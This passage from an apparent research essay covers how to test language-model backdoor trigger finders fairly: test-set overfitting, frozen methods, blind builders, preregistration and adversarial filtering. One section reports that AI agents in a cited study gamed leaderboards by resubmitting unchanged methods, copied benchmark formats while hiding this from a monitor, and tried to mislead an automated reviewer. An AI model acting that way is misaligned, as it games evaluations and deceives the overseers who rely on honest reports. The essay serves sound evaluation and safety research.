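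There were still some signs of overfitting. In the four largest accuracy competitions, the gaps between public and private scores were often bigger than a simple model of chance predicted. This was clearest among the top submissions and least clear among each team's first submission, as expected from overfitting. However, the model treats submissions as independent, even though many contestants use the same software libraries. Even a tiny gap is also statistically significant when there are hundreds of thousands of test items.

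Two other competitions had large gaps among their top submissions. One had a public test set of only 90 examples. The other had about 4,000, all brain recordings from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues reasonably set these competitions aside as unusual for machine learning. Test sets like these are much less unusual for discovery methods, whose developers often have fewer than 90 cases.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

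In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the inflation directly. They trained a model under 30 randomly chosen settings, such as different learning rates, then picked the best one by its score on a separate validation set, as textbooks recommend, and again by its score on the test set itself, which textbooks forbid. They repeated this 30 times for each of eight model designs on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in total.

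Choosing models on the test set raised the reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. On MRPC, a much smaller benchmark that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, it raised accuracy by 1.0 to 1.6 points. Nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs showed no gain, almost always because both ways of choosing picked the same model. On MRPC this happened in 13% of runs. The ranking of the eight designs did not change on CIFAR-10, and on MRPC two adjacent designs swapped places.

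Fregonara and colleagues call the effect statistically significant in every case, but their measure of the gain can't be negative, so a few positive runs are enough to make it significant. The size of the gain is more informative, and it was small. They also ran the chosen CIFAR-10 models on Recht and colleagues' 2,000 new pictures. The models chosen on the test set had no clear advantage there, so their extra accuracy on the original test set had been luck.

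This was a mild form of reuse. Random search does not learn from earlier scores, so it is more like testing a list of methods fixed in advance than like developing a method by studying each failure. The experiment also covers only one search with 30 settings, while a research field may reuse a benchmark for years. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They conclude that researchers should feel able to openly report tuning on the test set, which seems fair when all the methods compared were tuned that way and the test set is large.

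### Arithmetic problems that models had seen before

Language models can do well on a public test because its questions were in their training text. GSM8K is a public set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced a newly written counterpart, GSM1k. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and several model families scored lower in almost every size and version. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had seen some of the problems in training.

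The leading models in 2024 showed little or no loss. This is some evidence that the new problems were not simply harder, although a small increase in difficulty would barely lower the score of a model that solves nearly everything. Even the worst-affected model families could solve many problems they had not seen. Developers have since replaced the models tested.

GSM1k therefore mainly revealed leaked questions, like the agent that already knew the Mary-and-John circuit, and not adaptive overfitting.

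### A frozen detector on other people's cases

*AuditRepairBench* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem of testing discovery methods. It studies AI agents that repair faulty software. Each agent writes several possible repairs and selects one, which a separate evaluator then scores. Some agents use the evaluator's output while selecting, for example by reading its written reasons, so their leaderboard position can change when the organisers switch to another evaluator.

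Hu and colleagues built a detector that judges whether a change to an agent has cut off this flow of information. They tested it on 80 cases where they knew the correct answer because they had made the changes to the open agents' source code, including some sham changes.

They report the detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Here, a positive case is one where the flow has been cut. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC measures only how well the scores order the cases, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still use a badly chosen threshold.

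The detector's AUROC was 0.96 on the part of the 80 cases not used for training. It fell to 0.88 on five kinds of information flow that the team had chosen itself and held out from development. Two outside groups without access to the detector's code, weights or thresholds then found 79 more cases, which another party labelled. The team did not retrain or adjust the detector, and its AUROC on these cases was 0.83.

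Hu and colleagues consider this decline mild, because a detector that had only learned to recognise the original 80 cases should have done much worse. The outside cases included three kinds of information flow missing from the original set, and the detector picked up all three. The detector still works on the outside cases, but it makes about four times as many ordering errors as on the original ones. An AUROC of 0.96 means that it puts 4% of positive-negative pairs in the wrong order, and an AUROC of 0.83 means that it gets 17% wrong.

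It is unclear how much of the decline comes from overfitting. The outside cases may have been harder, as the new ImageNet photographs were. The detector combines four simpler ones, which scored between 0.89 and 0.95 on the original cases. Following Recht and colleagues' reasoning, one could check whether the combination keeps its lead over them on the outside cases. If all five fell by similar amounts, harder cases would be the more likely explanation. The sample is also modest, and each AUROC has a margin of about 0.03, so the overall fall is well established but the step from 0.88 to 0.83 is less certain. The developers also chose the outside groups, although those groups worked separately.

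### AI agents that climb a leaderboard

AI agents can try many more methods than human researchers, which gives them more chances to overfit. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026), five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on one fault in a small language model, such as deception or excessive agreement with the user. They proposed training methods, saw each one's scores on three to five public benchmarks, and tried to improve them. They could not see the test questions, and another benchmark was hidden from them entirely.

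For all ten faults studied, the method that ranked first on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. If the methods were worthless and each comparison were a coin flip, this would happen about once in a thousand times, so selection alone can't explain the gains. But the untrained model is a weak baseline, and a method can beat it even when the method's visible score is too high. When Chen and colleagues compare the best agent method with ideas from human researchers, they note that the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores and so is biased upward.

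When the agents optimised for a single benchmark instead of a variety, the improvement did not generalise. The same would probably be true of a trigger finder developed on networks from one training script, although the study did not test this.

Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods before their final checks, so it served as validation data. They then tested the chosen methods with Petri, an automated audit in which another language model invents new scenarios and talks to the trained model for up to five turns. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every fault and conversation length.

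After the runs, a monitor searched the record of each of the 1,601 attempts for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the ones it flagged. The researchers excluded 39 attempts, or 2.4%. These fell into three categories, with some attempts in more than one:

- In 26, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
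- In 10, an agent made training data that copied the format of a benchmark while trying to get it past the monitor.
- In 8, an agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a plan that broke the rules.

None of these attempts became a method the researchers reported, and only one, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard. The true rate of cheating could be higher than 2.4%, since that figure covers only what the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues also say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

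The resubmissions are the most relevant to test design because they isolate the effect of selection. The method stays the same, so the results differ only by chance.

### Ten thousand pictures and twenty networks

None of the image studies tested a discovery method, so extending their results to discovery methods is an inference. There is some reason for optimism, since ten years of competition on the same pictures produced better classifiers, and Hu and colleagues' detector remained useful on cases from outsiders. Developers of discovery methods may also run fewer variants, because each test case is a whole network and can take a lot of work to examine.

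The main reason for doubt is the small number of cases, which gives luck far more influence over which variant wins. The available evidence supports this, since tuning on the test set mattered more on the small MRPC dataset than on CIFAR-10. Two of the clearest outliers on Kaggle were also small, one with 90 examples and the other with seven human subjects.

Cases also need to be independent, because thousands of recordings from seven people provide limited evidence about an eighth person.

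Similarity among image classifiers may also have limited overfitting. Recht and colleagues suggest that standard training produces a fairly narrow range of classifiers, and they found that their CIFAR-10 networks shared many errors. Changing a learning rate affects a classifier's answers to every picture, whereas the developer of a trigger finder can add a rule for the three networks it missed, such as a special search for long phrases. Such a rule can fit a few known cases closely without helping on any others.

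A preserved ranking helps someone choose between two trigger finders, but someone who has scanned a model and found nothing needs to know how often the finder misses a trigger. Absolute rates of this kind changed when Recht and colleagues rebuilt the image tests, using pictures as close to the originals as they could find. New networks with different designs, training scripts or kinds of trigger would differ far more from the old ones, so the drop in performance could be larger even without overfitting.

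A team that builds new networks can borrow two precautions from the image studies. The first is to run an early version of its finder alongside the final one, on both old and new networks. If the final version loses most of its lead over the early one on the new networks, the team probably overfitted. If both versions' scores drop by a similar amount, the new networks are probably harder, although twenty of them may be too few to tell. The second precaution is to try each trigger again on fresh prompts. If the team keeps only networks whose trigger worked on all of ten trial prompts, some will have passed by luck, as in the coin example, and their triggers will work less reliably during the test. Retesting would reveal this before the team blames the finder.

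## How are the method frozen and the test cases kept unseen?

A team that tests its trigger finder on new networks has to show others that the finder didn't change after those networks were built, and that nobody who worked on it knew what they contained. Dividing the work among several people and fixing the order of the steps makes both claims more credible than good intentions alone, since people misremember their plans and notice things they weren't meant to see.

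### Writing down the claim

The developers first write down what they claim the finder can do, so that they can't later change it to fit whatever worked. "It finds backdoors" is hard to test, because they could explain any miss by saying they never meant that kind of backdoor. A better claim would be that the finder recovers trigger phrases of up to eight tokens in language models with one to eight billion parameters, succeeds on at least 70% of backdoored models, and flags at most 5% of clean ones.

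*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* shows how specific such a plan can be. Its researchers studied where in a language model a wrong plus or minus sign comes from, and whether removing a "minus" signal at the layers that write it would change the sign. They made six predictions for each of five models, nearly all with a numerical pass mark. For Phi-4, they predicted that the intervention would fail, changing at most 10% of the wrong signs, and it changed 6 of 145 (about 4%). If they had explained this failure only afterwards, readers could not have known whether the explanation would have predicted it.

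### Archiving the finder under an outside timestamp

Next, the developers put the finder's code, settings, prompts and scoring rule into an archive and compute its hash, a short string derived from the archive's contents. Changing a single character in the archive changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a different archive with the same hash. If the team publishes the hash before the test, anyone can later check that the finder wasn't changed between the freeze and the test.

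Someone outside the team needs to record when the plans were locked. The researchers locked six sign-error plans in git, a system for tracking versions of files, between 31 August and 15 September 2026, and their claim that the plans came before any held-out result rests on those dates. But git takes its dates from the user's computer, and users can change them or rewrite the history, so a timestamp kept only in a private repository proves little to outsiders. The researchers later published the repository, which lets readers inspect the sequence of versions, but readers still have to trust the dates.

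The fourth study in *What Does a Harness Repair?* has stronger evidence. Its researchers registered the plan with the Open Science Framework, an independent service that stores research plans, and committed the frozen version to git four minutes later. But an outside timestamp shows only that a plan existed on a certain day, not that the team hadn't already tried the test in private. A team that keeps its registrations hidden until publication could also file several plans and later reveal only the most convenient one. Researchers can rule out earlier trials by building the test cases after the timestamp, and can largely prevent this selective reporting by making the registration public at once.

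### Handing over to a separate builder

A different person now builds the networks. Developers who build their own test tend to make cases that suit their method, often without realising it, because they reuse their training script and their idea of what a trigger looks like. They also know the answers, which makes it hard to run the finder without helping it.

The builder receives the written claim and instructions for running the finder. If the test is adversarial, the builder also gets the code. The developers should not learn which kinds of trigger the builder has chosen, or how many of the networks are clean. The two sides should keep a record of answers to any questions, such as which file formats the finder accepts, because in a casual conversation the builder could learn which cases the developers are worried about, or the developers could learn which cases to expect.

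### Building and checking the cases

Before anyone runs the finder, the builder checks that each trigger works and that each control network is clean. Otherwise, a trigger that the network never learned could be counted as a miss by the finder. The builder must do these checks without the finder and settle the list of networks before the run, since dropping awkward cases afterwards would reintroduce selection.

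The builder also has to check the test software for leaks, because freezing the method does not remove them. *What Does a Harness Repair?* began with an automated search for better prompts and settings around a small language model. The search appeared to find an improvement, which held up on a second batch of data. A later audit found that the software had been sending the model the reference answer to each question as part of the conversation. The second batch could not reveal this, because every request in it contained the same leak. One simple check that did reveal it was to compare the number of tokens in each request with the number expected for the intended request.

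The researchers then planted six known defects in their equipment, one at a time, and repeated the measurements on new data. In 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate, the new data reproduced the distorted result. Seven of these nine followed directly from how the researchers had defined the quantity, so the count is not a good estimate of how often replication misses defects in general. It does confirm that new data collected with the same faulty equipment can reproduce a wrong result.

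For the trigger finder, a leak might be a folder named "backdoored" or a difference in file size between clean and poisoned networks. The builder can check for such leaks by testing whether a trivial program that uses only file names and sizes can tell the two apart better than guessing would.

Finally, the builder publishes a hash of the list of triggers so that nobody can later change the list to match what the finder returned. If a trigger is a short phrase, a developer could hash millions of likely phrases and look for a match. To prevent this, the builder adds a long random string to the list before hashing it.

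### Running once and judging blind

The builder, or someone else outside the development team, runs the finder once on each network, or as many times as the plan allows, so that the developers can't submit only the best of several outputs.

The plan also needs a rule for interruptions, because without one a team could restart whenever the early results looked bad. During the second study in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, the researchers' account ran out of money, so the hosting company shut down their machine and they had to continue on another graphics card. Their plan already had a rule for this. They repeated 900 earlier requests for each of the three models and got identical text every time. They also discarded the one evaluation that the shutdown had interrupted and reran it from the beginning.

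The judge then applies the frozen scoring rule without knowing which method produced each answer. This prevents favouritism when an answer is nearly right, such as when the planted phrase is "Quartz ledger:" and the finder returns "the quartz account". The builder can test how lenient the judge is by pairing each answer with the real trigger and with the triggers of several other networks, in random order. If the judge accepts many of the false pairings, the rule is too loose and the finder's score is weaker evidence of success.

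The builder reveals the triggers, the random string and the training scripts only after the scores are final. If the developers saw them earlier, they could argue over the scoring while knowing the answers. Releasing everything afterwards lets outsiders repeat the test and find mistakes in it.

### Reporting every deviation

Researchers rarely follow their plans exactly, so the report has to list each departure, with its date and what they knew at the time. Otherwise, readers could mistake a choice made after seeing the results for one made before.

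In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, the plan for the model Gemma specified layers 55 and 58, but the held-out data later pointed to layers 58 and 60. The researchers scored the layers they had frozen, and four of Gemma's five scored predictions narrowly failed. Across all five models, 23 of 29 predictions passed, including one that the researchers had added after the freeze and labelled exploratory. Without it, 22 of 28 passed.

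The paper's main text lists layers 58 and 60 for Gemma as frozen on the earlier data, but the appendix lists 55 and 58. The strong Gemma results in the main text therefore lack the protection against overfitting that its wording suggests. Readers can notice the discrepancy only because the researchers published exactly what they had frozen.

*What Does a Harness Repair?* raised a different problem, which was how much a small departure from the plan should matter. Its fourth plan promised to commit a list of hashes for the text of every request before the first replication request. The researchers saved the requests and hashes before sending them but did not commit the lists in time. They mentioned this beforehand as a harmless change. After they had read the results, Codex, an AI coding tool, reviewed the study and pointed out that under their own rule, any deviation made every claim merely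 descriptive. They accepted this and relabelled the whole study as descriptive, including the 5 of 12 claims that had met their criteria, though none of the 8,426 numbers in the analysis changed.

The penalty seems too heavy, since the missing lists did not affect any request, score or choice. But relaxing the rule after seeing the results would have been worse, because a team could then decide which deviations mattered based on whether it liked the outcome. A better plan would state in advance which deviations cancel a test and which only need reporting.

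### Registering a test for a model that does not exist yet

The sign-error plans were frozen when the held-out data already existed. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) avoided that weakness by using a language model that nobody outside its developer could yet run. The paper addresses p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. Researchers who use a language model to label data can easily do this by rewording the prompt or changing a setting.

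The test used two tasks in which there was nothing to find. In one, a model had to pick out AI-written texts among 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020, before language models were widely available. In the other, it had to say which day had fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. The later day had fewer calories in about half the pairs, so there was no real trend. Each of 11 configurations of prompts and settings counted as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the later day in at least 53% of the pairs.

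On 25 March 2026 they registered the configurations, the scoring and the rule for choosing the next model on AsPredicted, a public registration site. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. On GPT 5.4, the latest model before it, one configuration had produced a false result in the review task and six had in the diet task. Only one of these seven hacks carried over to Grok 4.20. In a wider comparison of 20 models, most of them released before the registration, hacks did not carry over to the next model in 17 of 23 cases for reviews and 32 of 44 for diets.

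Much of this failure to carry over may be due to luck. On 100 pairs, a model that picks days at random will reach 53% about 31% of the time. If each new model also picked independently at random, a configuration that had reached 53% by luck would fall short 69% of the time, which is close to the 73% that Thomas and colleagues observed for diets. The failures still support testing on a new model, since removing luck is one of the main reasons to do it, but they are weaker evidence that a prompt tuned to exploit one model's quirks will fail on another.

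Results on a new model can also pass a loose threshold by chance. In the diet task on Grok 4.20, three of the 11 configurations reached the 53% threshold, about as many as chance would produce. None reached the 59% that a conventional one-sided 5% test would require. The lower threshold made small shifts easier to study, but a team would need the stricter one to claim a discovery.

The difficult part of such a plan is specifying which future model counts. Thomas and colleagues recommend a rule that a stranger could apply to any new release, with limits on, for example, price or benchmark score, and a procedure for models that can't do the task. Their own plan excluded a model if more than half of its answers were unusable. Someone who registered on a random day during the period they studied would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next eligible model.

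*What Does a Harness Repair?* calls this a stronger standard than its own, because its freeze fixed the rules but did not prevent tuning to a particular model. Developers of a trigger finder could do the same by promising to test it on the next openly released model of a certain size. Someone would still have to plant triggers in that model, because a newly released model has no known triggers to check the results against.

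### Proteins and particle collisions

Other sciences have used sealed tests for much longer. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested methods for predicting the shapes of proteins every two years since 1994. Its organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they have determined, or soon will, but have not made public. Contestants receive only each protein's amino acid sequence and must submit a predicted shape by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures without knowing which team made which prediction. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did far better than its competitors in 2020, and access to the answers could not explain its success.

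CASP has an advantage over planted triggers because its cases come from nature, so no builder's habits can shape them. But its organisers can't order a protein that exposes a particular weakness. CASP also doesn't freeze every method. Human teams can change their approach from one protein to the next. The automated servers are closer to frozen methods, since they have to respond within a few days without human help.

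The LHC Olympics 2020 was more like an audit for hidden behaviour. Like the trigger finder's developers, physicists who search collision data for unknown particles don't know in advance what their target looks like. The organisers released labelled practice data and then three unlabelled "black boxes" of simulated collisions, one of which contained no signal. Contestants had to report whether a box contained a new particle and, if so, describe it.

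That empty box revealed a fault that the other two could not, because a method that always reports a discovery is right whenever there is something to find. But one empty box is too few to show how often a method reports a discovery when there is none.

### What happens when the developers come back

CASP needs new proteins for every round, but many benchmarks test each new version of a method on the same tasks. Developers who return to such a benchmark learn what it rewards. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The developer in their game really does get better at the tested tasks, but neglects the others. This specialisation concerns them more than inflated scores do. A trigger finder that works only on familiar networks has the same problem.

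Let $f(\theta)$ be the score of a model $\theta$ on task $f$, and let $\mu(f)$ be how much that task matters in the real world, with the weights adding up to 1. The evaluator wants a high value of

$$u_E(\theta) = \sum_f \mu(f)\, f(\theta),$$

but knows only some of the tasks. The evaluator announces a scoring rule, and the developer then chooses the model $\theta^M$ that should get the best published score.

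If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that whenever the evaluator is unaware of some tasks, in some situations the developer will build a model that is worse for society than another it could have built. The theorem doesn't mean that every fixed set fails. For instance, if the skills needed for phrase triggers also helped with date triggers, a public test of phrases alone might do no harm.

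Now suppose the evaluator keeps the tasks private and scores the developer on one of them, chosen at random. The developer has to guess what might come up. Let $\tilde\pi_E(f)$ be the probability that the developer gives to task $f$. The best strategy is then to maximise the average score under those probabilities, and Truong and colleagues bound the loss to society by

$$\max_\theta u_E(\theta) - u_E(\theta^M) \le 4B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \tilde\pi_E).$$

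Here $B$ is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any single task. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities.

Under the developer's beliefs, $\theta^M$ does at least as well as the model that would be best for society. It can do worse under the true weights only because those weights differ from the beliefs. On each task, the difference in weight can worsen the result by at most $B$ times its size. Summing over tasks gives a bound of $2B \cdot \mathrm{TV}$, so the published bound is looser than necessary.

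For example, suppose that 50% of real backdoors use phrases, 30% use dates and 20% use a tone of voice, while the developer expects 60%, 30% and 10%. The total variation distance is 0.1, and the published bound limits the loss to $0.4B$. Since the loss can never exceed $B$, the bound adds no information once the distance reaches 0.25. It is more useful for explaining why uncertainty encourages broad work than for estimating the loss.

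In the game, a private test can also encourage work on tasks that the evaluator has never heard of, as long as the developer believes they might appear. A colleague who only knows how to plant phrases could therefore get the team to prepare for dates as well by not revealing this limitation. This works only if the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test.

### How a private test leaks

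Each round of testing gives the developer more information. If the evaluator reveals $k$ tasks per round, the developer has seen $m = kt$ of them after $t$ rounds. Truong and colleagues show that, for a developer whose initial beliefs match the true weights, the loss is at most

$$4B\,\frac{m}{m + |F|},$$

where $|F|$ is the total number of possible tasks. With 400 possible tasks and ten revealed per round, the fraction $m/(m+|F|)$ is about 0.09 after four rounds and 0.5 after forty. This is a ceiling on the loss, so its rise does not prove that the loss itself grows.

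Their simulation used the answers of 48 AI models to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, to create an artificial world with 400 tasks and eight skills. The evaluator knew only 90 tasks, which used four of the skills. The loss did increase steadily over 200 rounds, and it increased faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks at a time. Revealing only one task per round slows the leak but makes each score very noisy, because the variance of an average over $k$ tasks is roughly proportional to $1/k$.

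Adding new tasks of the same kind doesn't solve this problem, because the developer is learning which kinds of task the evaluator favours, and another hundred phrase triggers would only confirm the pattern. In the model, the evaluator has to find out which kinds are missing, for example from reports of failures in real use, and shift the test towards them. When the simulated evaluator did this, the loss rose at first and then fell. The worst results came from revealing many tasks while rarely correcting the selection, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

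This is theory supported by a partly artificial simulation with no real developers. The simulated losses from leakage were small, below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real evaluators may also struggle to keep up. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a large collection of language-model benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

None of this matters within a single test of a frozen finder, because the finder can't change in response to the test cases. It matters again when the developers start on the next version. The builder should therefore vary the kinds of trigger between rounds, as well as the phrases, and keep the next mix secret until the new version is frozen.

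### Saturation is a different problem

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks for language models and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. They conclude that benchmark builders should not rely on secrecy alone to keep a test useful.

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer distinguish the best models, which can happen without overfitting. If five trigger finders each recover 19 of 20 hidden phrases and do equally well on new networks, the test is saturated but nobody has overfitted to it. Conversely, reuse can inflate every score on a test that still ranks the finders correctly. A secret test will also saturate if the methods become good enough to solve it, so the finding doesn't show that secrecy fails to prevent overfitting.

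The comparison of public and private benchmarks is also weak evidence about saturation, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, a 95% confidence interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%. Akhtar and colleagues also measured each benchmark's saturation at only one moment, so their data can't show whether public and private benchmarks saturate equally fast.

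Their measure compares the highest score, $s_1$, with the fifth highest, $s_5$:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}},$$

where SE is an estimate of the random error in the difference. A value near 1 means that the top five are practically tied. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the error as if a test with $n$ questions had only $\sqrt{n}$.

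This choice has a large effect. On a test of 400 questions with top scores of 90% and 85%, their formula gives about 0.79, which they class as high saturation. Using all 400 questions gives about 0.01. They report that the order of the benchmarks stays similar either way, but only 18% of benchmarks remain in the same one of five categories. Their headline result, that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated, may therefore depend on this choice.

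Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. Larger test sets were less saturated. This partly follows from the formula, but a test with more cases can also detect smaller differences. A test of twenty networks will stop separating good finders long before those finders are perfect.

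### Secrecy against outside checking

Keeping a test private also makes its mistakes harder to find, because outsiders can't read it and have to rely on the owner. Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems, such as wrong answers or overlap with training data, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied.

Readers also often have to rely on a single source for the scores. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Among the measurements that several organisations had reported, 52% differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Different settings may explain some of these disagreements, but readers often can't check because almost all the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat them.

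A benchmark's owner can keep the test cases private and still give outsiders ways to check them. An independent reviewer can inspect the networks under a confidentiality agreement and rerun a few submissions. The owner can also publish a general description of how the networks are built, some example networks not used for scoring, and a hash of the sealed set. MIB, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, combines public data with a private test set. Reporting rules such as the Ladder can limit what each submission reveals about the test cases.

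How long the test cases should stay secret depends on the purpose of the test. A builder who made twenty networks to test one frozen method can publish them as soon as the judge has finished, so that others can check the result. If several frozen methods will be tested on the same networks, and some can search the web, the builder should publish only after all of them have run.

A benchmark that accepts new submissions all year has to keep its current cases private, but it can publish each set when it retires it. Akhtar and colleagues advise builders to decide at the start when they will revise or retire a test. For discovery methods, the owner should replace a set after a confirmed leak or a round of detailed feedback, because the team that received the feedback then knows the networks. The owner should also replace it when the leading methods are too close to separate, or when people start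 finding kinds of backdoor in real models that the set doesn't contain.

Retired networks are still useful for development and for checking whether a new version has broken something that used to work, but someone may later mistake a score on them for a result on unseen cases. Reuel and colleagues' reporting system includes an optional label that marks a benchmark as active, deprecated or superseded by a newer version. For small sets of planted cases, the label should also give the date when the answers became public, so that readers can compare it with the date when a method was frozen.

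## How can the cases be made hard, fair and numerous enough?

After the team freezes its trigger finder, the builder must decide which networks to make. Almost any finder would pass a test of twenty easy networks, but adversarial filtering, which keeps only the networks the finder fails on, would give even a good finder a score of zero. Adversarial construction avoids that automatic zero because the builder chooses a difficulty in advance and counts every network built at that difficulty.

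### Keeping only the failures

Suppose finders A and B each miss the trigger in 20% of networks, and their misses are independent. Out of 1,000 networks, A misses 200, and B finds the trigger in 160 of those. On a test of these 200 networks, A scores 0% and B scores 80%. If the builder filters on B's failures instead, the scores reverse. The finders are equally good, so their ranking depends only on which one the builder used as a filter. Even if B missed 40% of all networks, it would score 60% on A's failures and look far better than A.

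On a test built from A's failures, a finder that shares most of its code with A would miss many of the same networks and also score badly. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that keeping only the examples that one model (the filter model) gets wrong encourages researchers to build models that are "different without being better". A new model can top the leaderboard by making different errors from the filter model, because the test leaves out the examples that would expose them. They add that filtering can remove all examples of a skill that the task requires if the filter model has already mastered it. A test built from A's failures might contain no short phrases, so nobody would notice if a new finder could not handle them.

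Filtering also raises the share of cases that the builder got wrong. If the builder failed to implant the trigger in 20 of the 1,000 networks, no finder can recover it there, so all 20 stay in the test. Their share rises from 2% of the original networks to about 9% of the filtered set.

### A reversal in Adversarial NLI

The best evidence on filtering comes from natural language inference (NLI), where a model reads a passage and decides whether a second sentence follows from it, contradicts it, or does neither. For *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), online workers received a passage and a target answer, and tried to write a second sentence that a model would get wrong. They had up to five attempts per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people then checked the target answers, and the test sets contain only examples that the model got wrong and whose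 answers the checkers confirmed.

The workers in round 1 wrote against BERT, a language model, so BERT scored 0% on that round's test. In rounds 2 and 3 they wrote against several versions of a stronger model, RoBERTa, which scored about 20%, below the 33% expected from guessing. But in round 3, RoBERTa had agreed with the writer's intended answer on more than 80% of the sentences, so its test score is a very poor measure of how often people could fool it.

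Nie and colleagues also report results for BERT and RoBERTa after training on the same two ordinary datasets, SNLI and MNLI:

| Test | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| MNLI | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| Round 1, written against BERT | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| Round 2, written against RoBERTa | 28.9% | 25.4% |
| Round 3, written against RoBERTa | 28.8% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa beats BERT on both ordinary tests but loses to it in the rounds that workers wrote to fool RoBERTa. This is the same reversal as in the example with finders A and B, although the RoBERTa models the workers tried to fool were trained on more data than the one in the table.

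### Eighteen filters, eighteen rankings

*WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite, an algorithm that filters examples without human writers. AFLite uses a large model to turn each example into a list of numbers. It then repeatedly splits the examples at random, trains a simple classifier on one part and uses it to predict the answers in the other. An example's predictability score is the share of predictions for that example that are correct. AFLite removes the most predictable examples and starts again with the rest.

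Adversarial filtering is sensible in principle, because an example whose answer a simple classifier can predict may contain a giveaway, such as a word that writers mostly use in false statements. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) reports that filtering SNLI cut model accuracy from 92% to 62%, while people still did well, and proposes filtered datasets as upgraded benchmarks. But its strongest evidence concerns training. Training a model on the filtered third of SNLI raised its accuracy from 28% to 46% on one kind of misleading sentence in a separate test. That is a good reason to remove giveaways from training data, but it doesn't show that a filtered test ranks models fairly.

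Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used each of 18 models in turn to filter the test data for four tasks, then evaluated all 18 on every filtered set to check how they ranked. Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for nearly all the models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none exceeded 45% after the strongest model had filtered it.

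The order of the models changed with the filter. Phang and colleagues note that some of this may be noise, because a few examples can change a model's rank when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%. But noise can't explain why models did especially badly on sets filtered with their own base model, where all except the weakest fell several places and none rose. The stronger filters also kept more examples whose labels people disagreed about, so comparisons depended more on disputed answers. In a later version, Phang and colleagues (2022) added a third technique, which alters the wording of existing examples, and again found that rankings could depend heavily on the choice of adversary.

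Bowman concludes that such tests measure neither relative nor absolute ability. The ranking depends on how similar each model is to the model used as the filter. The score means little because anyone who ever makes a mistake would score 0% on a test made up of their own mistakes. He also worries that low scores will lead readers to think current systems are worse than they are.

Phang and colleagues think adversarial datasets can work if they still reflect the task. They advise researchers to evaluate many different models and avoid judging difficulty by the adversary's own score. Their view may be reasonable for language models, but Bowman's stricter view suits discovery methods better because a builder may have only one or two finders to test.

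Filtering cases by how certain models respond can also bias the benchmark in those models' favor. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a medical safety benchmark, kept only harmful questions that models from at least two of five families had refused, which could make those families look safer. Its researchers checked for this by comparing 15 models from those families with three from others. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) finds that letting a language model write the test can change the ranking even without filtering. If an AI agent builds the backdoored networks, it should therefore run on a different model from any agent being tested.

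### Learning from failures without testing on them

Bowman still sees a use for adversarial examples in finding out what a test should cover. He points to *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), which sorted the development examples from Adversarial NLI by the kind of reasoning they need. A builder could similarly run the frozen finder on some practice networks and, if it often missed long phrases, make new networks with long phrases for the test. The test would include every new network and none of the practice ones, so the finder would have a fair chance to succeed.

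Another reply accepts that a test may contain too many hard cases and corrects for it afterwards. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, report a separate score at each level of difficulty. If $R_h$ is the success rate at difficulty $h$ and $p(h)$ is the share of cases at that difficulty, the overall success rate is

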